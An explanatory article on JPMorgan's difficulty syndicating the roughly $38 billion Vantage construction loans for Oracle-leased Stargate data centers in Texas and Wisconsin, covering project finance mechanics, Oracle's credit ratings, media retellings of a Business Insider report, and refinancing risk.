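# JPMorgan's difficulty in finding investors for Stargate data center debt

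## What is Stargate, and how does a bank sell a loan this large?

Stargate is a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers for artificial intelligence in the United States. Its partners are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Oracle, a software and cloud company; and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Much of the money has to come from lenders. JPMorgan Chase led the banks that provided one of the largest loan packages so far, about $38 billion for two campuses in Texas and Wisconsin. *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*, a January 2026 Business Insider article, reported that JPMorgan had met "diminished interest" as it sold pieces of the debt to other lenders and investors. Banks that lend on this scale plan to pass on most of the loan, so a shortage of buyers affects them first.

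### From a joint company to a label

OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate on January 21, 2025. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025) described a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years and immediately begin deploying $100 billion of it. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm.

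More than a year later, that company had hired no staff and was developing no data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, which relays The Information's reporting from three people involved. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not back projects of that size from a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. So it went back to its partners individually. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, a deal that OpenAI (2025) valued at more than $300 billion over five years. It made separate arrangements with SoftBank for other sites.

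By April 2026 the Financial Times was reporting that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture and preferred to lease capacity from others. OpenAI now calls Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to EMSNow's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. Peter Hoeschele, who helped lead Stargate at OpenAI, left for Meta in April with two colleagues, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). Baxtel's *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* reports that Sachin Katti, who came from Intel, was overseeing Stargate in August.

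"Stargate" covers separate deals with separate owners. A bank that finances a Stargate campus is lending to a company other than Stargate itself, and it has to examine that company and its contracts to know who will repay the loan.

### The sites

Stargate's first campus is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe builds the data centers and Oracle runs the computers. On September 23, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites. Oracle and OpenAI would develop three of them, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwest location that the partners identified a month later as Port Washington, Wisconsin, just north of Milwaukee. SoftBank would develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas.

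The table shows the six as of April 2026. The details come from *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centers through satellite images and company disclosures.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the computers | Planned capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 |
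| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | 1.2 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank | 0.3 at most |

A seventh site, in Saline Township, Michigan, joined later. Together the seven would draw over 9 gigawatts, roughly New York City's peak demand.

The $38 billion is for the two Vantage campuses. Vantage Data Centers announced the Shackelford County campus, Frontier, in August 2025 as a project of more than $25 billion, with ten buildings on 1,200 acres and 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. (Epoch AI's figure of 2 gigawatts is higher because it includes cooling and lighting as well as the computers.) In a joint release with OpenAI and Oracle, Vantage Data Centers (2025) said the Port Washington campus, Lighthouse, would cost more than $15 billion, have four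 buildings with close to a gigawatt of capacity, and be completed in 2028.

These are two of the five Stargate sites that the partners announced in September 2025, or two of the first six if Abilene is included.

### Who owes what to whom

Four parties stand between a ChatGPT user and the banks that paid for the building.

Vantage, the developer, finds land and power, puts up the buildings, and rents them to technology companies that install their own machines. Its largest investors in North America are DigitalBridge, an asset manager for digital infrastructure, and Silver Lake, a technology investor. In August 2025, FStech's *JPMorgan and MUFG to lead $22bn financing for Vantage Data Centers* reported that the two would likely contribute a combined $3 billion of equity to Frontier, which would take losses before any lender does.

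The borrower is a project company, a separate legal entity that owns one campus and owes the debt on it. Citing people close to the talks, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the developer Vantage was preparing such companies for the Texas and Wisconsin loans (reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*, 2025). If the project fails, lenders can take it, but they have little or no claim on Vantage's other campuses or its owners.

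Oracle, the tenant, leases the campus and installs the chips, which it owns. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) gives a projected capital cost of $53 billion for Frontier, about twice Vantage's figure, and most of the gap is probably the computing hardware. Oracle does not pay for the buildings up front. Texas keeps a public register of large construction projects, and its entry for one $955 million Frontier building, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), lists "No" for whether the tenant provides the funds.

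OpenAI buys computing power from Oracle and doesn't need to own the land, the building or the chips. A senior OpenAI executive told the Financial Times that the strategy was about how the company can "leverage other people's balance sheets". OpenAI also had little choice, because lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers so it took control of hardware*.

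OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle pays rent to the project company. The project company uses the rent to pay the banks interest and, over time, to repay the loan. Anything left goes to Vantage and its investors. The lenders therefore depend directly on Oracle's rent and only indirectly on OpenAI, though the distinction matters less if Oracle needs OpenAI's payments to afford the rent.

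This is project finance, which differs from an ordinary corporate loan, where a company borrows in its own name and repays the debt from all its earnings. J.P. Morgan, the bank's corporate and investment arm, says on its website that project debt is less flexible and more complicated but gives lenders tighter protections, and that the size of the loan depends on the cash the asset can generate.

At the Abilene site in west Texas, for example, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint project company, which borrowed $9.6 billion from JPMorgan in two construction loans, according to the bank. Oracle's rent under a 17-year lease will repay the loans. The lenders cannot claim repayment from Crusoe or Blue Owl, so if Oracle stopped paying, JPMorgan would end up owning the data center.

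### How a bank underwrites a loan and sells it

A developer wants to secure all the money for a data center campus before it signs with builders and orders equipment. It therefore asks one or two large banks to underwrite the loan, which means that they promise to provide the whole sum themselves, whether or not they later find other lenders to share it. Approaching fifty lenders for a few hundred million dollars each would take months, and the last few might refuse. A bank can also agree only to do its best to find lenders, which costs the borrower less but doesn't guarantee the money. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) describes banks and private credit firms, which are funds that lend directly to companies, competing to underwrite large data center loans.

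The lead bank studies the project, negotiates the interest rate, fees and lenders' rights, and signs a commitment to lend. From then on, the bank bears the risk that it won't find buyers for the loan.

A bank arranging a very large loan usually starts by sharing the risk with a few other banks, each of which underwrites part of the loan. The two Vantage loans followed this pattern. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had committed to the Texas loan by August 2025. That October, Amodeo reported for Bloomberg in *Record US$38b debt sale nears for Oracle-tied data centres* that five more banks, including Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and BNP Paribas, had received portions of the combined package in a first round of underwriting. A second round had just brought in more banks and institutional investors, and the lead banks were about to open the wider sale. Amodeo's sources were unnamed people with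 knowledge of the matter.

This wider sale is called syndication. The lead bank sends a description of the project and the terms to perhaps dozens of other banks, insurers, pension managers and credit funds, and each decides how much of the loan it would take, if any. If they ask for more than is on offer, the lead bank reduces their shares. If they ask for less, it has to wait, improve the terms or keep the rest. Each buyer becomes a lender with its own claim on the borrower. One bank normally stays on as agent, collecting the borrower's payments and passing them along. The part a bank has left on its own books at the end is called its hold.

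For example, a bank might underwrite a $10 billion loan, planning to keep $1 billion and sell the other $9 billion. If it finds buyers for only $7 billion, its hold is $3 billion, three times what it planned.

Suppose the borrower pays the bank a 1% fee, or $100 million, for underwriting the loan, and the bank gives up half a percent of each piece it sells to attract buyers. If the sale had gone to plan, the bank would have passed on $45 million and kept $55 million. Instead, it passes on $35 million and keeps $65 million, but it needs more capital because it still holds more of the loan. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, so that losses hit shareholders before depositors. If that part is a tenth, the bank would have needed $100 million of capital for the amount it planned to keep, and it needs $300 million for the amount it actually holds.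 Its fee income per dollar of capital is therefore about 22 cents instead of 55.

The bank also has less room for its next deal. Banks limit how much they will have at risk on any one company or industry, and some of these limits are set by law. If this bank's limit for the tenant is $4 billion, holding $3 billion of the loan leaves room for one more $1 billion holding, whereas holding $1 billion would have left room for three. Banks earn underwriting fees when they make new loans, so a bank that has reached its limits loses business even if every borrower is paying on time.

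The bank could sell the extra $2 billion by cutting the price. Traders quote loans and bonds in cents per dollar owed, with 100 as par. At 97 cents, the bank would take in $1.94 billion and lose $60 million, nearly all of the $65 million it had kept from the fee. Many banks in that position prefer to wait for better market conditions. Prices can also rise. Bonds for a Meta data center in Louisiana rose by as much as 10 cents on the dollar when they began trading in October 2025, which by Amodeo's account gave the asset manager Pimco a paper profit of about $2 billion.

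The borrower still gets its money if the loan doesn't sell. The bank that underwrote the loan committed to the full $10 billion and must provide it, so construction continues and **the bank is left holding the loan**. The borrower may have to pay more interest, because underwriting contracts often let the bank raise the rate within agreed limits when demand is weak. Whoever needs the next loan faces a greater difficulty, because the banks that would normally underwrite it may still be holding too much of the last one.

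### Ratings, margins and the price of insurance

A buyer considering a piece of such a loan looks first at credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as S&P, Moody's and Fitch give to borrowers and their debts. Ratings run from AAA down to D for default. BBB- or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is junk. Many insurers and pension funds can hold little or no junk debt. A newly formed project company has no track record, so lenders look instead at the rating of the tenant whose rent will repay them.

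Large US loans mostly carry a floating interest rate, which is a benchmark plus a fixed margin. The usual benchmark is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which banks and funds pay to borrow dollars overnight against US Treasury securities. Bankers measure margins in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Amodeo reported a margin of around 250 basis points, or 2.5 percentage points, for the Vantage loans. If SOFR stood at 4%, a lender with $1 billion in such a loan would earn about 6.5%, or $65 million a year.

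Data center bonds usually pay a fixed rate, which investors compare with the yield on US government debt (Treasuries). J.P. Morgan cites a $4.25 billion bond issued in June 2026 for a Hut 8 data center in Texas, which has a highly rated tenant on a 15-year lease. The bond priced at 1.65 percentage points over Treasuries, which the bank calls the narrowest gap ever for a data center construction bond.

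A credit default swap, or CDS, works much like insurance on a borrower. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a price of 150 basis points, protection on $10 million of debt costs $150,000 a year, and the price rises as traders grow more worried. The buyer need not own the debt. A bank that is too exposed to a tenant's rent can buy swaps on the tenant to offset part of the risk, while a hedge fund can buy the same swaps to bet that the tenant's credit will get worse. Both uses make the swap price a quick public measure of worry about a company, although heavy buying by a few banks can push it up for reasons that have little to do with the chance of default. Trading in these contracts surged as investors weighed the risks behind the AI boom, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026).

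## What did Business Insider report in January 2026?

Business Insider based its account of the sale on one person, described only as familiar with the situation. This person said that JPMorgan had met "diminished interest" in parts of the $38 billion debt, but that the sale had mostly gone well. Sites that retold the story repeated the claim of diminished interest and left out most of what the person said about the sale going well.

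### The unnamed source

According to the source, both campuses were "fully financed" and JPMorgan's syndication had been successful overall. The source said fewer new lenders were joining, but that the very large offering was nearly complete and the slowdown hadn't alarmed the bankers. The source conceded that banks and institutional investors had grown wary in recent months of too much exposure to Oracle, which had a lower credit rating than some of its AI rivals.

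The banks had underwritten the whole $38 billion, so the slow sale was a problem for them. Nothing in the source's account suggests that it threatened construction of the two campuses.

"Successful overall" is harder to interpret. According to Amodeo, the wider sale was about to open in October 2025, so by January it had probably been running for two or three months. Lead banks tend to approach the lenders most likely to agree first, so fewer replies come in toward the end of many large sales, and a slow finish is weak evidence of trouble. A slow finish still matters to the banks, since even a tenth of $38 billion is $3.8 billion. The source also described a slowdown in new participants, but that doesn't show how much money was missing, since lenders already in the deal could have taken larger shares.

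The source gave both explanations without ranking them, but the one about Oracle has worse implications than the one about the tail end. If buyers had had enough of one enormous offering, the next loan might sell normally. If they already held as much Oracle risk as they wanted, the next loan that depended on Oracle's rent would go to the same lenders, who would have less room for it. Later reporting supports the Oracle explanation. According to Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge*, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that JPMorgan and other banks had struggled to distribute such loans because lenders were reaching their limits for a single company.

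The source's reliability depends partly on who it was, and "familiar with the situation" could describe a banker, a lawyer or someone on the borrower's side. People close to an unfinished sale usually have a reason to call it a success, because buyers are more willing to join a deal that others want. Admitting that lenders were wary of Oracle works against that interest, so it is probably the more reliable part of the account.

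Business Insider went further than its source when it wrote that Stargate "may be exhausting the supply of available capital". On February 2, 2026, investors placed record orders for a $25 billion bond sale by Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). Oracle had announced the day before that it would also raise about $25 billion of equity that year, which reassured investors about its balance sheet. The sale shows that capital was available to Oracle on the right terms, but not that JPMorgan's task had become easy, because the bonds are Oracle's own corporate debt and many of the investors who buy such bonds don't face a bank's lending limits. Lenders seem to have lacked room on their books for more construction loans that relied on the same tenant.

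### Shah and Luria

Two people spoke to Business Insider by name, and Wilkins (2026) quotes both in *Trump’s Huge AI Project Is Running Into a Major Financial Problem*, a retelling for the technology site Futurism.

Dhaval Shah, a director in S&P's infrastructure ratings business, had heard from market participants that some banks "could be approaching the exposure levels they're comfortable with" on certain data center projects. Shah said only that this "may be" happening "in some cases", and did not mention Oracle or JPMorgan in the quoted sentence.

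Other reporting supports it, though. PFI's *DC deals go short*, from the project finance trade press, describes lenders who worried that data center deals would take over their entire loan book, and says that anyone trying to resell was facing "a tough crowd". Shah was talking about limits on lending to data centers, while the unnamed source was talking about limits on exposure to Oracle. A bank could reach one limit without reaching the other, but a share of the Vantage loans counts toward both.

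Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, said he was "very surprised these loans were even underwritten at the time" and that the market "has indicated this is not investment-grade debt".

The first remark is a judgment on the banks' decision in 2025. The loans depended on Oracle's rent, and in the banks' defense, S&P, Moody's and Fitch all rated Oracle investment grade that September. But two of the agencies were also warning that they might lower their ratings, so the banks had notice of the risk.

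Luria's second remark is about price, and whether it is right depends on whether "investment grade" means a formal rating or the returns that buyers demand. Insiders cited by the brokerage platform Longport said that at least $56 billion of construction loans for Oracle-linked data centers had obtained investment-grade ratings on the strength of future lease income, which is extremely rare for projects that are still being built. If the term means a formal rating, Luria's remark is wrong about those loans. It could still be right about returns, because a rating is an agency's opinion about the chance of default, and buyers who disagree with it may demand the returns they would expect from junk debt.

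There is some evidence that buyers were doing this. Bloomberg wrote in its February article that Oracle's own debt, which has a public market, had been "trading like junk" for weeks. Shares in a construction loan change hands privately and much less often, so the Vantage loans had no comparable public price. Any claim about how investors viewed them has to rely on Oracle's bonds or on private conversations.

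The loans' margin of about 2.5 percentage points may also have discouraged investors. Molla's *Banks prepare record $38 billion debt financing to fund Oracle-tied data centers* cites a Bloomberg report that the loans would last four years. PFI reports the same margin on a one-year loan from Morgan Stanley to another data center developer, Core Scientific. The two borrowers differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but a lender that could earn 2.5 points for a one-year commitment might want more for four. If so, JPMorgan would have had to improve the terms, sell the loans below par, or wait.

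### How other sites retold the story

Business Insider's headline ended on a mild note: "Wall Street is eyeing it carefully." Futurism's announced a major financial problem.

Wilkins kept the statement that both campuses were fully financed and credited it to a person familiar with them, but left out that person's view that the sale had succeeded overall. Wilkins also omitted the source's description of a sale that was slowing near its end, and the bankers' lack of alarm. Without these details, a reader would assume that JPMorgan had failed to sell the loan.

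Wilkins also changed what the lenders were wary of, from Oracle in the source to Stargate as a whole. Wilkins wrote in Futurism that banks and other investors were nervous about putting more money into the "megaproject". Stargate includes sites where Oracle has no role, such as SoftBank's in Milam County, Texas, and a lender worried only about Oracle could still finance those.

The article opens with a warning, attributed to analysts, that Stargate's finances could soon become unsustainable. Neither Shah nor Luria goes that far in the quotations. Shah described some banks nearing their limits, and Luria criticized loans the banks had already made. The article also makes smaller mistakes. Wilkins writes that JPMorgan was looking for investors interested in "servicing" the debt, but it is the borrower who services a debt, by paying the interest and principal. The phrase "two of the first five"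 data centers also leaves out Abilene.

Briefly, a site that condenses news articles, then summarized the Futurism piece. Its *Trump's Huge AI Project Is Running Into a Major Financial Problem* (2026) says JPMorgan "is struggling to find investors", without indicating that this claim came from one unnamed person who also called the sale a success. The summary does mention that the campuses were "reportedly fully financed".

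The investment site Rallies carried a similar story, *Oracle Secures 15% Stake in TikTok JV*, that doesn't mention Business Insider. It also said both campuses were fully funded, but it attributed the slowdown to "syndication bankers", in the plural. It dated the loan to late January 2026, about three months after Bloomberg had reported that the banks were preparing to sell it. It said the money was going to a joint venture between Oracle and OpenAI, but the borrowers are Vantage's project companies. Rallies added, without attribution, that institutional investors were holding out for higher yields or avoiding further exposure. That claim is plausible, but it shouldn't count as a second confirmation of Business Insider's report.

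### What S&P had said about Oracle

Wilkins wrote that S&P said in September 2025 that it was considering cutting Oracle's rating below BBB. The claim has some basis, but its sequence of events is wrong.

S&P issued its warning in July 2025, when it changed the outlook on Oracle's rating from stable to negative but left the rating at BBB. An outlook is an agency's view of where a rating may go, usually within two years for S&P. A negative outlook means a cut is possible, but many companies keep their rating after receiving one.

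S&P might lower Oracle's rating if the company's debt stayed above 3.5 times its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) over the next two years with no clear path to improvement, according to *Oracle faces negative outlook at S&P as cloud growth strains cash flow*, from the financial news site Investing.com. By S&P's measure, the ratio was 3.3 in May 2025.

In September S&P affirmed the BBB rating and kept the negative outlook, but gave Oracle more room by raising its downgrade threshold from 3.5 to 4. Another Investing.com article, *Oracle's credit ratings affirmed amid AI infrastructure expansion* (2025), reported on September 24 that S&P accepted Oracle's need to spend heavily before its new contracts brought in revenue. S&P still forecast that the ratio could rise above 4 in Oracle's 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. Moody's also had a negative outlook on its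 equivalent rating, Baa2, while Fitch rated Oracle BBB with a stable outlook.

The retellings also make it unclear that Oracle, rated BBB, was two cuts away from junk status. Wilkins gives the boundary correctly but then immediately suggests that Stargate's finances could become unsustainable. Briefly shortens the argument further, writing that a rating below BBB "would push Oracle toward junk status". That is literally true, but a reader could easily conclude that a single cut would be enough.

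Business Insider accurately described Oracle's rating as lower than those of some of its peers. S&P and Moody's both affirmed their ratings again when Oracle announced its plans to raise equity, according to IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex*. In July 2026, a year after the first warning, S&P cut Oracle's rating by one step to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, according to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026).

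### How much was unsold, at what price, and who held it

Neither the source's quoted remarks nor the retellings give a figure for the unsold debt. "Diminished interest" could describe banks with $2 billion left to sell or $12 billion. The source's mention of a tail end suggests an amount closer to $2 billion, but "successful overall" could describe a wide range of outcomes. It's also unclear which loan was selling slowly. Molla gives $23.25 billion for Texas and $14.75 billion for Wisconsin, and a lender could want one and refuse the other.

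The price matters as much as the amount, since a discount of three cents on the dollar on $3.8 billion would cost the banks $114 million. The January accounts don't show whether JPMorgan was offering discounts, so it's unclear whether buyers disliked the loan or only its terms.

They also don't show who was holding the unsold part. JPMorgan led the sale, but at least seven banks had underwritten portions of the debt by October 2025. Split evenly among seven, $3.8 billion comes to about $540 million each, which banks of that size could keep without much trouble. If JPMorgan held most of it, the bank would have a large position in two unfinished campuses with the same tenant, in addition to the $9.6 billion it had lent against Oracle's rent in Abilene. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* later named JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley among the banks seeking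 to pass the growing credit risk of data center loans to other investors, and used the $38 billion package to illustrate the scale of the problem.

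## How was the $38 billion loan built, and what secures it?

The $38 billion package began as a loan for Frontier, Vantage's campus in Texas. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan and MUFG were leading the loan, which was then $22 billion. McNamee noted in *JP Morgan and MUFG to lead US$22b data centre financing deal* that the banks had not yet set its price. Over the next two months the loan grew, more banks joined, and JPMorgan and MUFG added a second loan for Wisconsin.

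### From $22 billion to $38 billion

The reported size of the Texas loan changed almost at once. GMT8 Press' *JPMorgan Chase and MUFG lead a consortium providing over $20 billion* (2025), a short retelling of Bloomberg's reporting on August 22, put the loan at about $23 billion and said the final size wasn't settled because the project's costs were still being calculated. It also named the first banks to join JPMorgan and MUFG in underwriting the loan: BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SMBC) and Bank of America.

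On September 4, Bloomberg Law reported that the addition of Wisconsin had brought the package to roughly $38 billion. Several banks had committed to the Texas loan by then. Amodeo reported the exact split, shown in the table below, on October 24. Amodeo's list of first-round banks includes Wells Fargo but not Bank of America. Both lists may be partial, so it's unclear whether Bank of America left the deal or just wasn't mentioned.

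Amodeo expected the wider sale to open as soon as the following Monday, but it seems to have started later. In November, an investor told the credit news service Octus that the banks were still "building a book", meaning collecting indications of how much each buyer would take, and that the launch should come in a few weeks (Octus' *Banks Prep Series of Multibillion-Dollar Debt Offerings for Oracle*). If it did, the sale may have been open for less than two months when Business Insider wrote about it in January, rather than the two or three months implied by an October launch.

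| | Frontier, Texas | Lighthouse, Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $23.25 billion | $14.75 billion |
| Announced cost | Over $25 billion | Over $15 billion |
| Reported equity | $3 billion | No public figure |
| Planned completion | End of 2028 | 2028 |

### How little the owners put in

Lenders originally funded 88% of the $25 billion Texas project with a $22 billion loan, and Silver Lake and DigitalBridge provided the other $3 billion as equity. The loan later rose to $23.25 billion. If the equity stayed at $3 billion, the budget is now $26.25 billion and the lenders' share is about 89%.

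The Wisconsin figures are less consistent. Stan (2026), in *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub*, calls Lighthouse a roughly $15 billion project, which is barely more than the $14.75 billion loan. At that cost, the owners would be contributing $250 million, or less than 2%. Lenders are unlikely to have accepted that, so the true budget is probably higher. If the loan covers 88% of the cost, as in Texas, the campus would cost about $16.8 billion, which is consistent with Vantage's own "more than $15 billion".

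Such a high share of debt increases the owners' return if the campuses gain value. Suppose Frontier cost $25 billion, $22 billion of it borrowed, and was worth $30 billion once finished and leased. The owners' $3 billion would have become $8 billion. If the campus were worth only $22 billion, they would have nothing left, and the lenders would bear any further loss. A bank lending on an office block with no tenants would want the owners to put in much more than 12%. These banks accepted 12% because Oracle had agreed to rent the campuses.

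### A loan paid out in stages

Octus calls the two debts term loans, and Amodeo calls them senior secured credit facilities. The reported terms fit the fuller label "delayed-draw term loan A", though neither source uses it.

A term loan is a loan of a fixed sum with a final repayment date. Banks like to hold a term loan A, in which the borrower repays some of the principal regularly. A term loan B, which leaves nearly all the principal until the end, goes mostly to investment funds. "Delayed-draw" means the lenders commit to the whole sum at signing but pay it out as building proceeds.

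In a typical construction loan, the project company sends the agent bank a request for money every month or so, along with the builders' invoices. An engineer working for the lenders checks that the builders have done the work and that the remaining money is enough to finish the job. The agent then collects each lender's share. A lender with 2% of the Texas loan would have committed $465 million in total and would send $10 million toward a $500 million request.

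This saves the borrower interest, because it pays the full rate only on money it has drawn, plus a much smaller commitment fee on the rest. Vantage's commitment fee isn't public. If it were 0.5% a year and $10 billion of the Texas loan were drawn, the project company would pay about $720 million a year at current rates, compared with about $1.5 billion if it had drawn the whole loan on the first day.

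Lenders can refuse further draws if the project runs into trouble, so they don't have to lend all $38 billion before seeing whether Vantage can build the data centers. But they must keep the cash available for years, earning only a fee on the undrawn portion. Banks are used to this because companies keep large unused credit lines with them. Many investment funds would rather invest all their money at once, so an undrawn construction loan is harder to sell to them than a bond.

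Amodeo reported that the borrower pays only interest on the loans during construction and starts repaying principal after operations begin. A campus with no finished buildings earns no rent, so the interest usually comes out of the loan itself. If Vantage drew the Texas loan evenly over three years and received no rent in that time, the average balance would be about $11.6 billion and the interest would total roughly $2.3 billion, a tenth of the loan. The actual amount should be lower, because Frontier has ten buildings and the first ones can earn rent while work continues on the others.

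### The interest bill, and the rent to cover it

Once the project companies have drawn all $38 billion, the margin of about 2.5 percentage points comes to about $950 million a year, not counting the 1% fee the banks later offered to buyers.

SOFR, the loan's benchmark rate, costs more than the margin. It was 4.02% on December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SOFR at 4.02%; January 2027 Hike Priced at 59.5%* (2026), which adds $1.53 billion a year in interest. The full rate is therefore 6.52%, and total interest is about **$2.48 billion a year**. Texas accounts for $1.52 billion of that and Wisconsin for $0.96 billion.

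The loan's floating rate passes changes in the lenders' own borrowing costs on to the borrower. The Federal Reserve (2026) raised its target range in September, and traders in early December saw a better than even chance of an increase in January. Each quarter-point increase adds $95 million a year in interest on the full $38 billion. Lenders to single projects usually insist that the borrower swap most of its floating interest for a fixed rate, because the rent doesn't rise with SOFR. Whether Vantage's project companies have done this isn't public.

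Project lenders want rent to exceed the loan payments to leave room for surprises, so they set a minimum debt service coverage ratio, which is the income available in a year divided by the interest and principal due that year. The minimum for these loans isn't public. The table assumes a ratio of 1.3, a constant interest rate of 6.52%, and a tenant that pays all the running costs, so all the rent is available for the debt. The last two rows show equal yearly payments that would repay the loan by the end of the period.

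| What the rent has to cover | Debt payments per year | Rent needed at 1.3 times |
|---|---|---|
| Interest only | $2.48 billion | $3.22 billion |
| Interest, and full repayment over 19 years | $3.55 billion | $4.61 billion |
| Interest, and full repayment over 15 years | $4.05 billion | $5.26 billion |

Oracle's rent for the campuses isn't public either, but another Vantage campus, in Goodyear, Arizona, gives a rough comparison. Bisnow's *Vantage Lands $735M Loan To Refinance New Phoenix Campus* cites a Fitch report that a tenant with the highest possible credit rating took six leases there that started at $89 per kilowatt per month. Fitch put that rent at 18.6% below the market, which implies a market rate of about $110. At that rate, Frontier and Lighthouse's combined capacity of up to 2.4 gigawatts would earn about $3.2 billion a year.

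That covers the interest with nearly the assumed safety margin, but it falls well short of what the project companies would need to pay off the loans within a 15- or 19-year lease. Either Oracle is paying much more than the Goodyear figures suggest, or the plan relies on cheaper debt or a smaller safety margin later on. A higher rent is plausible because the two Stargate campuses are expensive to build, and a landlord normally sets the rent on a custom-built property to earn a return on its cost.

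### The loan is meant to be temporary

The loans last four years, with two one-year extension options, which is why PFI describes a potential term of six years. If the four years run from late 2025, the loans fall due in late 2029, or in late 2031 if the borrower uses both options. Vantage plans to finish both campuses in 2028. It would then have about a year to replace the debt, or about three with both extensions.

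The project companies can't repay the loans from rent by then. On a 15-year repayment schedule starting at the end of 2028, they would pay back about $1.6 billion of principal in the first year and still owe more than $36 billion in late 2029. After three years of payments, they would still owe about $33 billion, so they will have to borrow from other lenders to repay the banks.

This is the usual plan for data centers, as described in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) by Clifford Chance, a law firm that advises on these deals. A bank or private credit fund pays for construction, and a rated bond, known as the take-out, repays that lender once the building is finished and earning rent. The take-out can be, for example, a project bond, a bond sold privately to insurers and other institutions, or a security backed by the lease or the mortgage.

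The project companies and the banks both have reasons to split the borrowing this way. Investors such as life insurers want many years of steady income and would rather not risk the building going unfinished, so they should accept a lower return after completion than the banks require during construction. On $38 billion, a rate one percentage point lower would save the project companies $380 million a year. The banks get their money back and can lend it to another developer.

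The extension options protect the borrower if construction runs late or the bond market is weak when the loans come due. Lenders usually attach conditions, such as a fee, a higher margin, or proof that the borrower has met all its obligations. Any such conditions on the Vantage loans are private. With an extension, the lenders may have to wait until 2031 for money they expected in 2029, but they may still prefer that to forcing a default on a campus whose tenant is paying rent.

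Vantage has refinanced finished buildings before, but the Goodyear loan that Bisnow reported was for $735 million, about a fiftieth of what the two Stargate campuses will need, and had a much stronger tenant. Clifford Chance says that the tenant's credit and any guarantee behind the rent limit how high the take-out bond can be rated. S&P now rates Oracle BBB-, so if it cuts that rating again, it would probably rate the refinancing as junk. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the lawyers Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues (2026), also warns that refinancing may become a real threat if credit quality deteriorates. The banks are therefore exposed to Oracle's credit rating around 2029 as well as to its ability to pay rent. Even if Oracle makes every payment, a lower rating could make their loans hard to refinance.

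### What the lenders can claim

The loans are senior, so the lenders are paid first from the project company's money, and secured, so they can take its property if it defaults. The detailed security documents aren't public, but PFI's account of a smaller project shows what such a package normally contains. Bondholders in Polaris Forge 2, a North Dakota data center leased to an Oracle subsidiary, have a first claim on nearly all the project's assets, contracts and cash flow, as well as a reserve holding six months of debt payments. A six-month reserve for the Vantage loans would need about $1.24 billion to cover interest alone.

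The Texas and Wisconsin campuses have separate loans, but a contract can let the lenders to one campus claim the other. It isn't public whether these loans include such a clause. The clause would matter if one campus had a local problem, such as with its power supply, but much less if Oracle failed, because Oracle is the tenant at both.

Oracle owes only rent, and the lenders have no claim on its chips. If Oracle stopped paying, the project company could pursue it for breaking the lease, and the lenders could take over the project company and do the same. The lease terms would determine what they could recover from Oracle.

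A lease's value to the lenders would also depend on which Oracle company had signed it. *Port data center operator drops PSC lawsuit* (Ziehm) identifies the company dealing with Wisconsin's utility rules as Oracle America Cloud Services, rather than the parent. A subsidiary can have far fewer assets than its parent, and a landlord normally can't collect from the parent without a guarantee. Clifford Chance calls the parent's guarantee the foundation of an investment-grade deal and advises lenders to require it when the tenant signs the lease. The Vantage leases are private, but the construction loans' reported investment-grade ratings suggest that the Oracle parent company backs the rent in some form.

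### What a strong lease looks like

Oracle has disclosed the length of its leases only as a range for the whole group. According to a company filing quoted by TechRadar, at the end of November 2025 it had $248 billion of lease commitments that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity. Their terms run from 15 to 19 years. The Vantage leases are probably among them. A 15-year lease starting in 2028 would run until 2043, so whoever refinances the banks' loan would have more than a decade of contracted rent.

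Clifford Chance explains that rating agencies give almost no value to renewal options, which the tenant is free to refuse, so the debt has to be repayable within the lease's first term. Fitch applied this reasoning to Polaris Forge 2 and found that rent from the initial 15 years was enough to repay the debt.

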